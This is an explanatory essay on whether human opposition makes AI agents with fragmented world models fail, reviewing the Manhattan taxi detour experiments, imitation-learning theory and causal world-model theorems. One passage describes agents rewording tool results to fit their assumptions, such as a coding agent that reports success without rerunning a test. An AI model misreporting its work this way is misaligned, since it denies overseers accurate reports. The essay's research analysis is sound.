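# Adversarial Opposition as a Test of Fragmented AI World Models

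## World models, detours and the claim about resistance

A world model is a system's internal representation of a domain's states and how actions change them. A driver's mental map of a city is one example. An AI system can do a task well even if its world model is wrong in many places, and the errors may show only when something forces the system off its usual course. The claim about resistance is that people who oppose an AI system, whether by defending a computer network against it or competing with it for customers, would keep forcing it off course, so a system that succeeds in calm or cooperative settings would fail against them.

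If the claim is true, opposition gives some protection against a capable but confused agent (an AI system that takes its own actions to pursue a goal). Anyone who relies on that protection is in danger if the claim is false, because the agent's confusion will not stop it.

### What a world model is

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there and pick the best one before acting. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected the approach because "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that can look around has little use for a stored picture. Deep learning revived the idea. AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging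 ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who calls "world model" "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who defines a world model more narrowly as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". LeCun's sense is the one that matters for resistance, because an agent has to predict what happens if it turns left, and also what happens if somebody has blocked the left turn.

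World models can be explicit or implicit. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a navigation tool in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. One way to build the tool is to record every street and junction and let a search algorithm find the route. This map is explicit, so anyone can open and correct it. Another way is to train a program on turn-by-turn directions from past trips to predict the next turn. If this program has a map, it is implicit, and an outsider has to infer it from the turns the program treats as possible. Under Vafa and colleagues' standard, the program has recovered the true world if, after any valid sequence of moves, the continuations it treats as possible are exactly those that the world allows.

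Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn much as the turn-predicting program does. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and may gain some implicit knowledge of the world from that training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) contrasts this with designs in which the agent consults a separate simulator to predict an action's results.

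An implicit world model can also be fragmented, meaning that its parts work locally but do not fit into one consistent picture. For example, a commuter may have driven to work for ten years by turning left at the bakery and right after the school, without ever needing a map of the town. If she learned the way to the swimming pool in the same manner, she may think the pool is far to the north of her office when the two are back to back. Both routes still get her where she is going, so driving them never reveals the mistake. But if roadworks close the street past the school, she will have trouble finding a detour, because her list of turns doesn't include the neighbouring streets.

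How closely language models resemble this commuter depends on what counts as having a world model. In the weak sense described by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a system has a world model if an observer can decode the state of the world from the system's internal activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, play a causal role in what the system does, and support generalisation to new situations. On their reading of the evidence, language models mostly have world models only in the weak sense, because of their training data. A network trained on randomly generated games of the board game Othello passed tests of coherence that a network trained on championship games failed. Random play reaches positions from all over the game, while good players keep to a small part of it. Human writing has similar gaps, since people write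 down what they find worth describing, and a model trained on it ends up with something like "a collection of partly inconsistent sketches".

### The argument

Set out in steps, with "detour" meaning a forced departure from the course the system would have taken, after which it can still reach the goal, the claim runs:

1. A fragmented world model is enough for success on familiar routes.
2. Detours expose the errors in a fragmented world model.
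3. Resistance forces detours.
4. So agents with fragmented world models fail against resistance.

The premises do not establish the conclusion. An agent can still reach its goal after an error in its model is exposed. Resistance may also force detours that miss the places where the model is wrong, or force them so rarely that the agent gets back on course each time. The argument works only if premise 3 means that resistance pushes agents into their errors often enough, and hard enough, that they do not recover.

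Premise 1 has the best support. In the Manhattan taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained programs that gave nearly perfect directions although the street maps implied by their output made no sense. The same group gave language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, yet scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two descriptions of the same situation alike. Van Duijn and colleagues report a similar result in physics, where models predicted the paths of planets accurately but the laws of force that researchers extracted from them did not carry over to new problems. Even *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), which argues for explicit world models, concedes that language models may do well on many tasks without them.

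The main evidence for premise 2 is again the taxi experiment, in which the programs broke down once the experimenters forced them off their routes. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) offers a reason why such errors can go unnoticed until then: text is already a description of the world, so a language task partly hides the lack of a stable picture, while an interactive environment does not. However, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inner workings of one of the taxi models and found a faithful map of Manhattan. Under detours, the model failed to track its own position on that map. The distinction matters for the argument, even if it may not matter to a defender, because an agent with a coherent map could also fail, and its failure would not show that the map was fragmented.

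Premise 3 is an empirical claim. The evidence comes from game-playing programs facing opponents who search for their weaknesses, language-model agents dealing with customers and business rivals, attacks on defended computer networks, and environments whose rules change. Whether the conclusion follows depends mostly on agents' ability, after a detour, to observe, try again, or go somewhere with less opposition.

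### Who has linked incoherence to fragility

Vafa and colleagues write in their abstract that "such incoherence creates fragility" and that using such a model on "related but subtly different tasks can lead to failures". Their example is a driver who meets detours, and they make no claim about people who fight back. They call some of the detours "adversarial", but a fixed rule chose these, replacing the program's top-ranked turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

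In *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), MIT's news office put it more broadly, warning in its own words of serious implications for systems in real-world use, since a model that does well in one context "might break down if the task or environment slightly changes". Ashesh Rambachan, the paper's senior author, speaks in the same article about a different worry, whether scientists can use such models to make discoveries. Live Science's headline, *Large language models not fit for real world use, scientists warn*, went further than either, and no experiment on taxi routes could support it.

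Other writers have argued from the opposite direction, that a coherent world model would make a system robust. Quanta Magazine held that a program with a consistent street map "could have easily rerouted around the obstructions". In a 2022 position paper, LeCun asked why people act well in situations they have never met. He suggested that the answer may lie in their ability to learn world models, as Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* reports. This reasoning is appealing partly because of how we judge one another. Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?* quotes Rambachan, who finds it hard to imagine a person who can get around New York without understanding its map. A person's success on the route is good evidence that they understand the map, but the taxi programs show that we can't safely infer the same of a machine. None of this establishes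 premise 3, which further assumes that human resistance affects an agent the way roadworks affect a driver.

### Whether current agents have fragmented models

The argument applies only if the agents in question have fragmented world models. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, hold that current language-model agents have only fragmented ones. They divide an agent's world model into seven parts, including the effects of its tools, the limits of its abilities, the other parties it deals with (adversaries among them), and cause and effect. They rate current agents' models of other parties as implicit and partial, and their causal models as largely absent. The knowledge these agents do have is scattered across prompts, network weights, memory stores and controlling code.

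They also describe a habit that would be harmful under resistance. When a tool's result contradicts an agent's assumption, the agent may reword the result to fit the assumption when it should revise the assumption. One of their examples is a coding agent that fixes an error, reintroduces it in a later edit, and then reports success without rerunning the test.

These are judgements, though, and the paper contains no new experiments. "Fragmented" in it also mainly means that the pieces are stored in different places, and a world model spread over five stores can still be consistent. Van Duijn and colleagues do describe inconsistency, but much of their evidence comes from small networks trained for a single task and from language models as old as GPT-4, so it would be rash to infer from it how patchy the newest agents' world models are.

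Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argues that people have world models only in a loose sense, as "complicated messy thought patterns" that approximate the formal ideal when they work well. If that is right, the network defender and the business rival have fragmented world models too, yet people cope with detours all the time. Fragmentation would then be a matter of degree, and what matters would be whether resistance forces an agent into situations its model doesn't cover.

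### Chance, indifferent obstacles and opponents

Some detours come from chance disturbances, such as a dropped connection or an accident that blocks a lane. Others come from indifferent obstacles such as rules, delays and changed conditions. These are more systematic than chance and may last for months, but nobody put them there to make the agent fail. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with indifferent obstacles, a grid puzzle in which hazards can spread and the agent can be moved to another square during a run. An opponent, by contrast, is a person or system that chooses its actions to make the agent fail, including which detour the agent has to take.

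A small calculation shows why an opponent could be so much worse than chance. A blind spot is a class of situations that an agent reliably misjudges although it performs well elsewhere. Let *q* be the share of possible detours that lead into one. If detours are picked independently at random, the probability that at least one of *n* detours hits a blind spot is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in a thousand and twenty detours, that is about 2 percent. An opponent who knows where the blind spot is and can steer the agent there needs only one detour, however small *q* is. An agent can therefore have an excellent average record and a terrible worst case that testing against random trouble is unlikely to reveal.

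All of this depends on what the opponent knows and can do. If *q* is one in a thousand, an opponent who tries detours at random needs a thousand attempts on average to find the blind spot, or fewer if they can learn from near misses. An opponent with a copy of the system can make those attempts in private and train an adversarial policy, a strategy for beating that particular system by exploiting its blind spots. A defender who meets an unfamiliar intruder only once has no such chance to practise. If he simply blocks whatever he notices, the agent's task is not very different from getting past an indifferent obstacle.

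### Unfamiliar conditions and fresh observation

Detours do damage largely through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Either can occur without the other. Roadworks may send a commuter on a detour through the familiar neighbourhood where she grew up, and heavy snow may make her usual road unfamiliar. Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced turn disturbed their taxi model's internal representations no more than a free one. The harm came when repeated forcing carried the ride into conditions that training had almost never included. Resistance made up of moves that the agent has often met in training may therefore achieve little, even if the people behind it are determined.

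Much also depends on what the agent can observe. In a closed loop, a system gets a new observation after each step and can correct its plan. In an open loop, it acts without new observations, like a commuter who follows a memorized list of turns with the windows blacked out. The taxi programs were close to that position, since they received only the origin, the destination and the turns taken so far. Van Duijn and colleagues, however, define agents as systems that observe the effects of their actions and adapt to them. Brooks's slogan regains some force for such a system, because a street sign can stand in for a missing map. The main reply to the claim about resistance is therefore that agents with feedback and retries can get by with patchy knowledge. But feedback helps only if the agent can act again. A wrong turn delays the commuter by five minutes, while an intruder who trips an alarm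 may lose access to the network permanently.

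## The Manhattan taxi experiment

The first two premises of the argument rely heavily on the taxi experiment that Vafa and colleagues published in 2024. Their networks handled detours very badly or very well depending on which rides they were trained on, a difference that popular accounts usually leave out.

### Streets and rides

The researchers needed a world whose rules they knew completely so that they could mark every turn right or wrong. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each street labelled with one of eight compass directions. The median intersection has two ways out.

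The rides come from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's records for 2014. These give each ride's pickup and dropoff points but not its route, so Vafa and colleagues generated the routes. For one training set, they used the shortest path between the two points. For another, "noisy shortest paths", they imitated traffic by adding random amounts to the street lengths, and repeated this 50 times so that the same two points could have many good routes between them. They also made a set of random walks, which start at a random intersection, take a random legal turn at every step and count wherever they end up as the destination. These walks don't resemble real taxi trips, but they cover the city far more thoroughly.

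| Training set | Sequences | Tokens | Average tokens per sequence | Size of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 41 | 89 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 55 | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 52 | 1.5 billion parameters |

Each sequence lists the origin, the destination, the turns ("north, east, east") and an end marker. The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models, and they learned only to predict the next token in these sequences.

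When undisturbed, the networks produced valid trips 96 to 99 percent of the time between pairs of endpoints that were absent from the training data. A trip was valid if every turn existed and the trip ended at the destination. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

### Why correct turns prove little

All three networks passed two standard tests of whether such a network has learned its world. In the first, nearly 100 percent of their top-ranked next turns were legal. In the second, a probe, a simple program that predicts the current intersection from the network's internal activity, was correct in 91 to 99 percent of cases.

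Legal moves are weak evidence that a program tracks the state of a game, as a variant of Connect Four shows. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a column stays legal until it fills up. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would therefore make legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions.

Two situations can permit the same next move and differ only several moves later, so checking only the next move can miss the difference. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves distinguishes them, but that sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations, using two metrics they call compression and distinction.

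Suppose two rides start at the same corner and have the same destination. One goes east and then north, the other north and then east, and both reach the opposite corner of the block. The same continuations are now legal for both. If the network accepts "north, west" after one ride but rejects it after the other, it has made a compression error, because it has failed to treat two routes to one place as the same situation.

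Distinction concerns the opposite mistake, treating two different corners as the same. Imagine a corner with a bakery and a corner with a school, each with a street leading north. A driver who goes north from the bakery can turn west at the next junction, but a driver who goes north from the school cannot. The sequence "north, west" therefore separates the two corners, although the first move alone does not. Distinction recall is the share of such real differences that appear in the network's output. Distinction precision is the share of differences in its output that are real.

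The shortest-path network scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression and 0.20 on distinction recall, and the noisy network did about as badly. The random-walk network scored 1.00 on distinction recall but only 0.50 on compression. It could tell places apart, but half the time its output differed for two routes to the same place.

The compression test is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the network treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently. The scores also depend on how probable a turn must be to count as accepted. Vafa and colleagues set the cut-off at 1 percent. When they lowered it to 0.01 percent, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall, so it looks much more coherent than it did in the headline results. The shortest-path network still scored poorly, at 0.36 and 0.29.

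A low score may also reflect the kind of routes in the training data as much as missing knowledge of the streets. Shortest-path data contains almost no rides that double back, so a network trained on it will give doubling back a tiny probability even where the street exists.

### Maps with impossible streets

The researchers also drew the street map that each network's directions implied. Their algorithm starts with the true intersections and adds real streets for as long as a generated ride stays legal. When the ride takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds an invented street, choosing the one that lets the ride continue legally for the most steps. Invented streets can be at most half a mile long in the main version, and no intersection can have two streets leaving in the same direction.

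Even with this benefit of the doubt, the random-walk network's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. With the limits on street length and the number of streets at each intersection, the algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides onto the map it was building. When the researchers loosened both limits, it still failed on 1,323.

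Vafa and colleagues also checked whether an accurate map with a few random errors would look just as bad. They took rides from the true map, corrupted them at the network's own error rate, and ran the algorithm again. The result was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not random. However, this test used only the network's output. Beckmann and colleagues later looked at the internal activity of one of the taxi networks and found a faithful map there.

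The mapping exercise also revealed a weakness that appears even without detours. The researchers picked origins and destinations evenly from across Manhattan instead of following the patterns in the training data. That change alone cut the share of valid trips from over 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent, depending on the network.

### The detour test

For the detour test, the researchers gave a network an origin and a destination and let it generate a route one turn at a time. At each step, with probability *p*, they replaced the turn it proposed. The "random" version used a randomly chosen legal turn, and the "adversarial" version used the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The network then continued with the substituted turn in its record of the trip. After every detour, a valid route of fewer than 100 steps to the destination still existed, so a network with the true map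 would have scored 1.00 throughout.

This is the share of trips that were valid:

| Training set | Kind of detour | *p* = 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
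| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors run up to 0.05, which would fit about a hundred trips per cell. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little.

MIT's news office reported that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail". That is hard to reconcile with the random-walk network's results, since it completed 97 percent of its trips when the researchers overrode half its turns at random. The article also quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1 percent of the streets cut accuracy to 67 percent. That figure matches the shortest-path results, but the researchers overrode about 1 percent of the network's turns and didn't close any streets.

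Detours onto the lowest-ranked legal turn hurt the shortest-path network about as much as random detours did. At a 1 percent detour rate, 66 percent of trips were valid with lowest-ranked detours and 69 percent with random ones. The city's layout is probably part of the reason, because at an intersection with two exits, the lowest-ranked legal turn is usually the only alternative to the network's first choice. The network was also so fragile that worse detours could hardly have done more damage.

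The kind of detour affected the random-walk network's results only under very heavy interference. At a detour rate of 75 percent, the network completed 0.51 of its trips with lowest-ranked detours and 0.74 with random ones, a gap of more than three standard errors. One possible reason is that the turns this network ranks lowest tend to lead away from the destination. Another is that a randomly chosen legal turn is sometimes the one the network had proposed, so random detours would change fewer turns. The second explanation fits the other rows poorly. If half of the random substitutions had changed nothing, the shortest-path network should have completed about 0.81 of its trips at a detour rate of 1 percent, but it completed 0.69.

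### How often a single detour was fatal

A success rate for whole trips mixes together how many detours a trip meets and how much harm each one does. To separate them, let the recovery rate *r* be the probability that a network gets back on course after a detour. If every detour carries the same risk, a trip of *n* steps succeeds with a probability of roughly

*S* ≈ *s*₀ × (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

where *s*₀ is the success rate without detours.

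The shortest-path sequences average 41 tokens. With *p* at 1 percent, the share of these trips with no detour is 0.99⁴¹, or about 0.66. The share that succeeded was about the same, 0.69 with random detours and 0.66 with lowest-ranked ones, so nearly every detour caused the trip to fail. Solving the formula for *r* gives a recovery rate of about 12 percent for random detours and 2 percent for lowest-ranked ones.

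The noisy network looks more fragile than the shortest-path network in the random row, where 0.52 of its trips were valid, but its longer trips could explain this without a worse recovery rate. At 55 tokens, about 0.58 of trips meet no detour, and 0.96 of those succeed, so the expected share of valid trips is 0.55 even if every detour is fatal.

These estimates are approximate. The 41 tokens include the origin, the destination and the end marker, and with 38 turns the undisturbed share rises to 0.68. Detours are impossible at intersections with only one exit, so they were rarer than the formula assumes and each must have been somewhat more likely to make a trip fail. Trips also vary in length, which matters more as *p* grows. At 10 percent, only about 1 percent of 41-step trips would avoid every detour, but 8 percent of trips succeeded with random detours. If half the trips took 20 steps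 and half took 62, the average would still be 41, but about 6 percent would avoid every detour. The standard error is the biggest problem, since two standard errors above 0.69 is 0.79, which would imply a recovery rate of nearly one half.

The random-walk network, by contrast, recovers from almost every detour. Its training sequences average 52 tokens, so at a detour rate of 75 percent a typical trip has about 39 detours, and the network chooses only one turn in four. To complete 74 percent of such trips, it must recover from about 99.3 percent of random detours. For lowest-ranked detours, the recovery rate is about 98.3 percent. These failure rates would look negligible in a test of single detours, but over whole trips they add up, and the network failed about a quarter of its trips with random detours and half with lowest-ranked ones.

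The same calculation at 50 percent gives a recovery rate of 99.9 percent for random detours. Each detour was roughly nine times as likely to cause a failure when the researchers overrode three quarters of the turns as when they overrode half. Heavy forcing makes trips longer, which inflates the estimated risk at 75 percent, but even if those trips ran to 100 steps, the ratio would be about five. The formula assumes a constant risk per detour, but the risk rose with the share of turns overridden, as one would expect from Beckmann and colleagues' finding that the damage comes from repeated forcing.

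An opponent could stop the shortest-path network with a single push, but would need dozens of pushes in quick succession to have a 50% chance of stopping the random-walk network.

The content of the training rides seems to have mattered more than size. The random-walk network was about 17 times as large as the shortest-path network and trained on 39 times as many tokens. But size does not explain the difference in robustness, because the noisy network was just as large as the random-walk one, trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path one, and was still fragile. A random walk with some of its turns replaced at random still looks much like a random walk, so detours hardly took the random-walk network outside the conditions of its training. It may have been robust because its model of the city was better, as theorems connecting robustness with accurate models would suggest, or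 because it had trained on similar routes.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues repeated the detour test with the two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random ones. Both played legally in every undisturbed game. With 1 percent of moves overridden at random, the championship network completed 66 percent of games legally, and with 10 percent overridden, it completed only 5 percent. The network trained on random games completed at least 96 percent legally at every override rate up to 50 percent, with either kind of detour.

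An Othello game lasts about 60 moves, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, about 55 percent of games would have no detours. The championship network did slightly better than that, which implies a recovery rate of about 30 percent for random detours. This is higher than the estimate for the shortest-path taxi network, but still very low.

The language models in the paper were tested on the seating puzzles instead. Here a compression error means treating two descriptions of the same situation differently. For example, if A sits in the middle, B and C must be two seats apart. Stating that as well adds no information, so a coherent solver should accept exactly the same further statements with or without it.

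The researchers gave the puzzles to eight language models, which solved 77 to 100 percent of those whose statements fully determined the answer. Their compression scores ranged from 0.08, for Llama 2, to 0.53, for the larger of two Qwen 1.5 models. One sentence in the paper gives the maximum as 40 percent, but the paper's results include the 0.53. Distinction recall ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. If anything, the compression scores are too high, because the researchers tried only five continuations for each situation.

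The puzzles had no detours, however, so they don't show whether the inconsistency would have made the language models fail under disturbance. The evidence linking incoherence to failure under detours comes only from the smaller networks.

### Retraining in 2025 and 2026

The original random-walk network went through its training data only once. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance had generally not levelled off by then, so they trained new networks on the same data for six passes. They compared ordinary next-token training with three alternatives. Two of these trained the network to predict several tokens ahead, by different methods. In the third, called next-latent prediction, the network also learns to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next turn. This is meant to make the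 network keep a compact running summary of the taxi's location, since a transformer can otherwise look back at the whole list of turns.

| Training objective | Valid trips, no detours | Compression | Valid trips, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens, separate predictions | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens, joint prediction | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
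| Next latent state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The ordinary transformer kept 85 percent of its trips valid, compared with 74 percent for the original. The 11-point difference can't be attributed to longer training alone, because Teoh and colleagues made other changes too. Their networks had 48 layers, like the original, but 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They also limited the test to endpoints at most 50 steps apart, down from 100, to avoid mistaking failures of long-range planning for errors in the map, and shorter trips meet fewer detours. The comparison between the four objectives is more reliable because they shared the same set-up, and next-latent prediction cut the failures under detours from 15 percent to 5.

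Among the retrained networks, compression scores correspond only weakly to performance under detours. This is awkward for the original paper, because Vafa and colleagues took the correspondence between their metrics and detour performance as support for the metrics. The network with by far the lowest compression score handled detours slightly better than the ordinary one, while two networks with almost equal scores differed by ten points under detours. Four networks are too few to establish how the two measures are related, but they do show that a network with a low compression score need not be as fragile as the shortest-path network.

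Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, reused the shortest-path data. They trained networks of the original design for 30 passes and tested each on 1,000 trips with random detours at a rate of 1 percent, each of which had to differ from the network's first choice. Ordinary training scored 0.692, almost the same as the original 0.69. Their best variant, which predicts eight tokens ahead and ties those predictions to the internal states the network later reaches, scored 0.733.

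This larger test also makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 trips, the standard error falls to about 0.015, and the ordinary network's recovery rate is again about 12 percent, with a plausible range from about zero to 25 percent. The best variant, which had much more training and a better objective but still saw only shortest paths, recovers after about 25 percent of detours.

Neither group reports results for lowest-ranked detours. Next-latent prediction might help against those too, but the retraining results cover only disturbances chosen without regard to the network's weaknesses.

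### A blindfolded driver and an adversary that does not plan

The networks in these experiments were small and learned only from lists of turns. A language model planning a route through Manhattan has a lot of other knowledge to use, including descriptions of the city and its street grid, and it may be able to consult a real map. The results from an 89-million-parameter network trained from scratch therefore don't show how well a language model would handle detours.

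The test was also less forgiving than most real environments. The networks had no street signs to read, and one illegal turn made the whole trip invalid. In a run of 10,000 rides with detours, Beckmann and colleagues found that 25.6 percent ended in an illegal move and 10.7 percent stopped in the wrong place. About 70 percent of the failures were therefore attempts to take a street that wasn't there. A driver could often correct this mistake by looking and picking another street, though some of those trips would presumably have gone wrong later anyway.

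In another respect, the test was mild. The adversarial rule had information that few real opponents have, the network's own ranking of the legal turns, but made very little use of it. The rule intervened at random, so it could not target the intersections where a detour would do the most harm. It also did not look ahead to where the substituted turn would lead, or learn from one trip to the next. An opponent that plans, like those researchers have trained against game-playing programs, does all three, and it has no reason to leave a route to the destination open.

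## What success and failure under detours reveal about a model

The shortest-path taxi network almost never went wrong when left undisturbed, but it rarely recovered once the experimenters pushed it off its route. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, had described this pattern long before and explained it without referring to world models.

### How one mistake leads to others

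Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a copying program's losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the program picks a wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations the expert visits, the task has *T* steps, and each step costs at most 1. The program's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*ε*. The reasoning goes like this:

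1. As long as the program stays in situations that the expert visits, it has a chance of *ε* at each step of making its first mistake. Over *T* steps, this adds up to at most *Tε*.
2. The mistake may take the program somewhere the expert never went, so its training contains no examples from there.
3. It may therefore get every remaining step wrong, which costs up to *T*.
4. The chance multiplied by the cost is *Tε* × *T*, or *T*²*ε*.

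A program with an error rate of one in a thousand would average 0.04 mistakes on a 40-step trip if its mistakes had no after-effects. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.6. Doubling the trip's length doubles the average to 0.08 and quadruples the upper limit to 6.4.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some tasks do show this quadratic growth, but it also gives conditions for avoiding it. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a program errs with probability *ε* in the situations it gets itself into, its total cost over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *uTε*. A wrong turn in a city grid has a small *u*, but an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose the whole rest of the task.

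In their training method, DAgger, the program acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the program reached, and the program is retrained on those answers. In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), errors grew strongly with task length under plain copying and less so under DAgger, probably because programs trained with DAgger could recover. The taxi networks fit this explanation, since only the random-walk network's training included enough unusual positions for it to recover from forced turns.

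Plain copying is sometimes less fragile. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the copy's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to task length, and not at all if the total reward at stake stays fixed. This holds if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the program applies one rule at every step and could in principle match the expert, and training uses logarithmic loss, the penalty also used to train language models. In their test with a simulated walking robot, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk.

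However, this result covers only runs in which the program chooses its own actions. A forced turn can put it where neither it nor the expert would have gone, which may be why a network that is very reliable on its own can fail badly after just one such turn. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, but at most polynomially when they are discrete, such as a taxi's turns.

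### What robust success proves

A program can fail after a detour simply because it never practised in the situations that follow. Success under many different disturbances is much more informative than such a failure. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) worked out what an agent must know to succeed in this way.

In their setting, an agent makes a decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on variables such as weather and traffic. A causal model of the setting specifies which variables affect which others, and how strongly. An intervention is a change that somebody makes to a variable from outside, for instance by closing a road. Regret is the shortfall between what the agent achieves and what the best possible policy would achieve. Richens and Everitt proved three things:

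- If an agent chooses optimally under every intervention in a large set, its choices determine the exact causal model of everything that affects its payoff.
- If its regret is never more than *δ*, its choices determine an approximate causal model. The errors in this model grow linearly with *δ* when *δ* is small, and weak causal links may be missing.
- In the other direction, a causal model with small errors is enough to find choices with low regret. This regret also grows linearly with the errors.

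*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition for why choices alone can reveal so much about a model: an agent that keeps control of its payoff through all kinds of disturbance must take account of whatever affects the payoff, whatever affects those things, and so on.

In an invented example, an observer infers one probability from a driver's choices. A tunnel always takes her 30 minutes. A bridge takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, and she has to choose before she can see it. The observer tells her that it will rain with probability *m*, and that otherwise the police will keep the bridge clear. If *r* is the chance of a jam in the rain, the bridge takes 20 + 40*mr* minutes on average, which equals the tunnel's 30 when *mr* is 0.25. So if she switches from the bridge to the tunnel as *m* rises past 0.5, she is acting as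 though *r* were 0.5. Richens and Everitt's proof uses mixtures of interventions in the same way, to find the points where the best choice changes.

The example also shows why the errors grow with regret. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the driver accepts being one minute slower than necessary. She may switch anywhere between *m* = 0.45 and *m* = 0.55, and the observer's estimate of *r* will fall between 0.45 and 0.56. If she accepts two minutes, the estimate will fall between 0.42 and 0.63, so twice the regret allows roughly twice the error.

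### The assumptions behind the theorems

The assumption that matters most for resistance is that the agent's decision does not alter the environment. For example, the driver's choice of the bridge must not add to the traffic on it. Forecasting and classification satisfy this assumption, but most of the tasks people want agents for do not. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) notes that an autonomous car affects the traffic and the behaviour of other drivers. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions do affect the environment, including settings with several agents. However, their method extracts the model from optimal policies, which real agents seldom have.

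The agent must also do well under interventions on every variable in the environment and under random mixtures of those interventions. The interventions are "local", meaning that the change to a variable cannot depend on the values of the others. This excludes an opponent who waits to see which way the agent goes before blocking the road. The theorems also may not hold in some finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average.

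Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. This strengthens their conclusion, because handling unannounced changes requires at least the same knowledge as handling announced ones. But opponents rarely announce what they are doing, so an agent with a perfect causal model could fail because it did not know that anything had changed.

### Agents with multi-step goals

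The follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deals with agents that act over many steps and change their surroundings as they go. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its rules never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability *P* of each result of each action, with an error of at most

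√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof again relies on a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent will perform some action 100 times and must commit, by its first move, to one of them: that a certain result follows at most *k* times, or that it follows more than *k* times. If the agent's choice switches when *k* is about 30, the probability of the result must be close to 0.3.

If an agent's chance of achieving 50-step goals is at most 10 percent below the best possible, an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by up to 0.11. For 500-step goals, the maximum error falls to 0.03. But for an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the error at 50 steps can reach 0.02, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can meet the performance standard without having learned such rare events. This is one way a capable agent can have a blind spot, which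 could be dangerous if an opponent can make the rare event happen often.

The theorem does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not encode anything about the probabilities.

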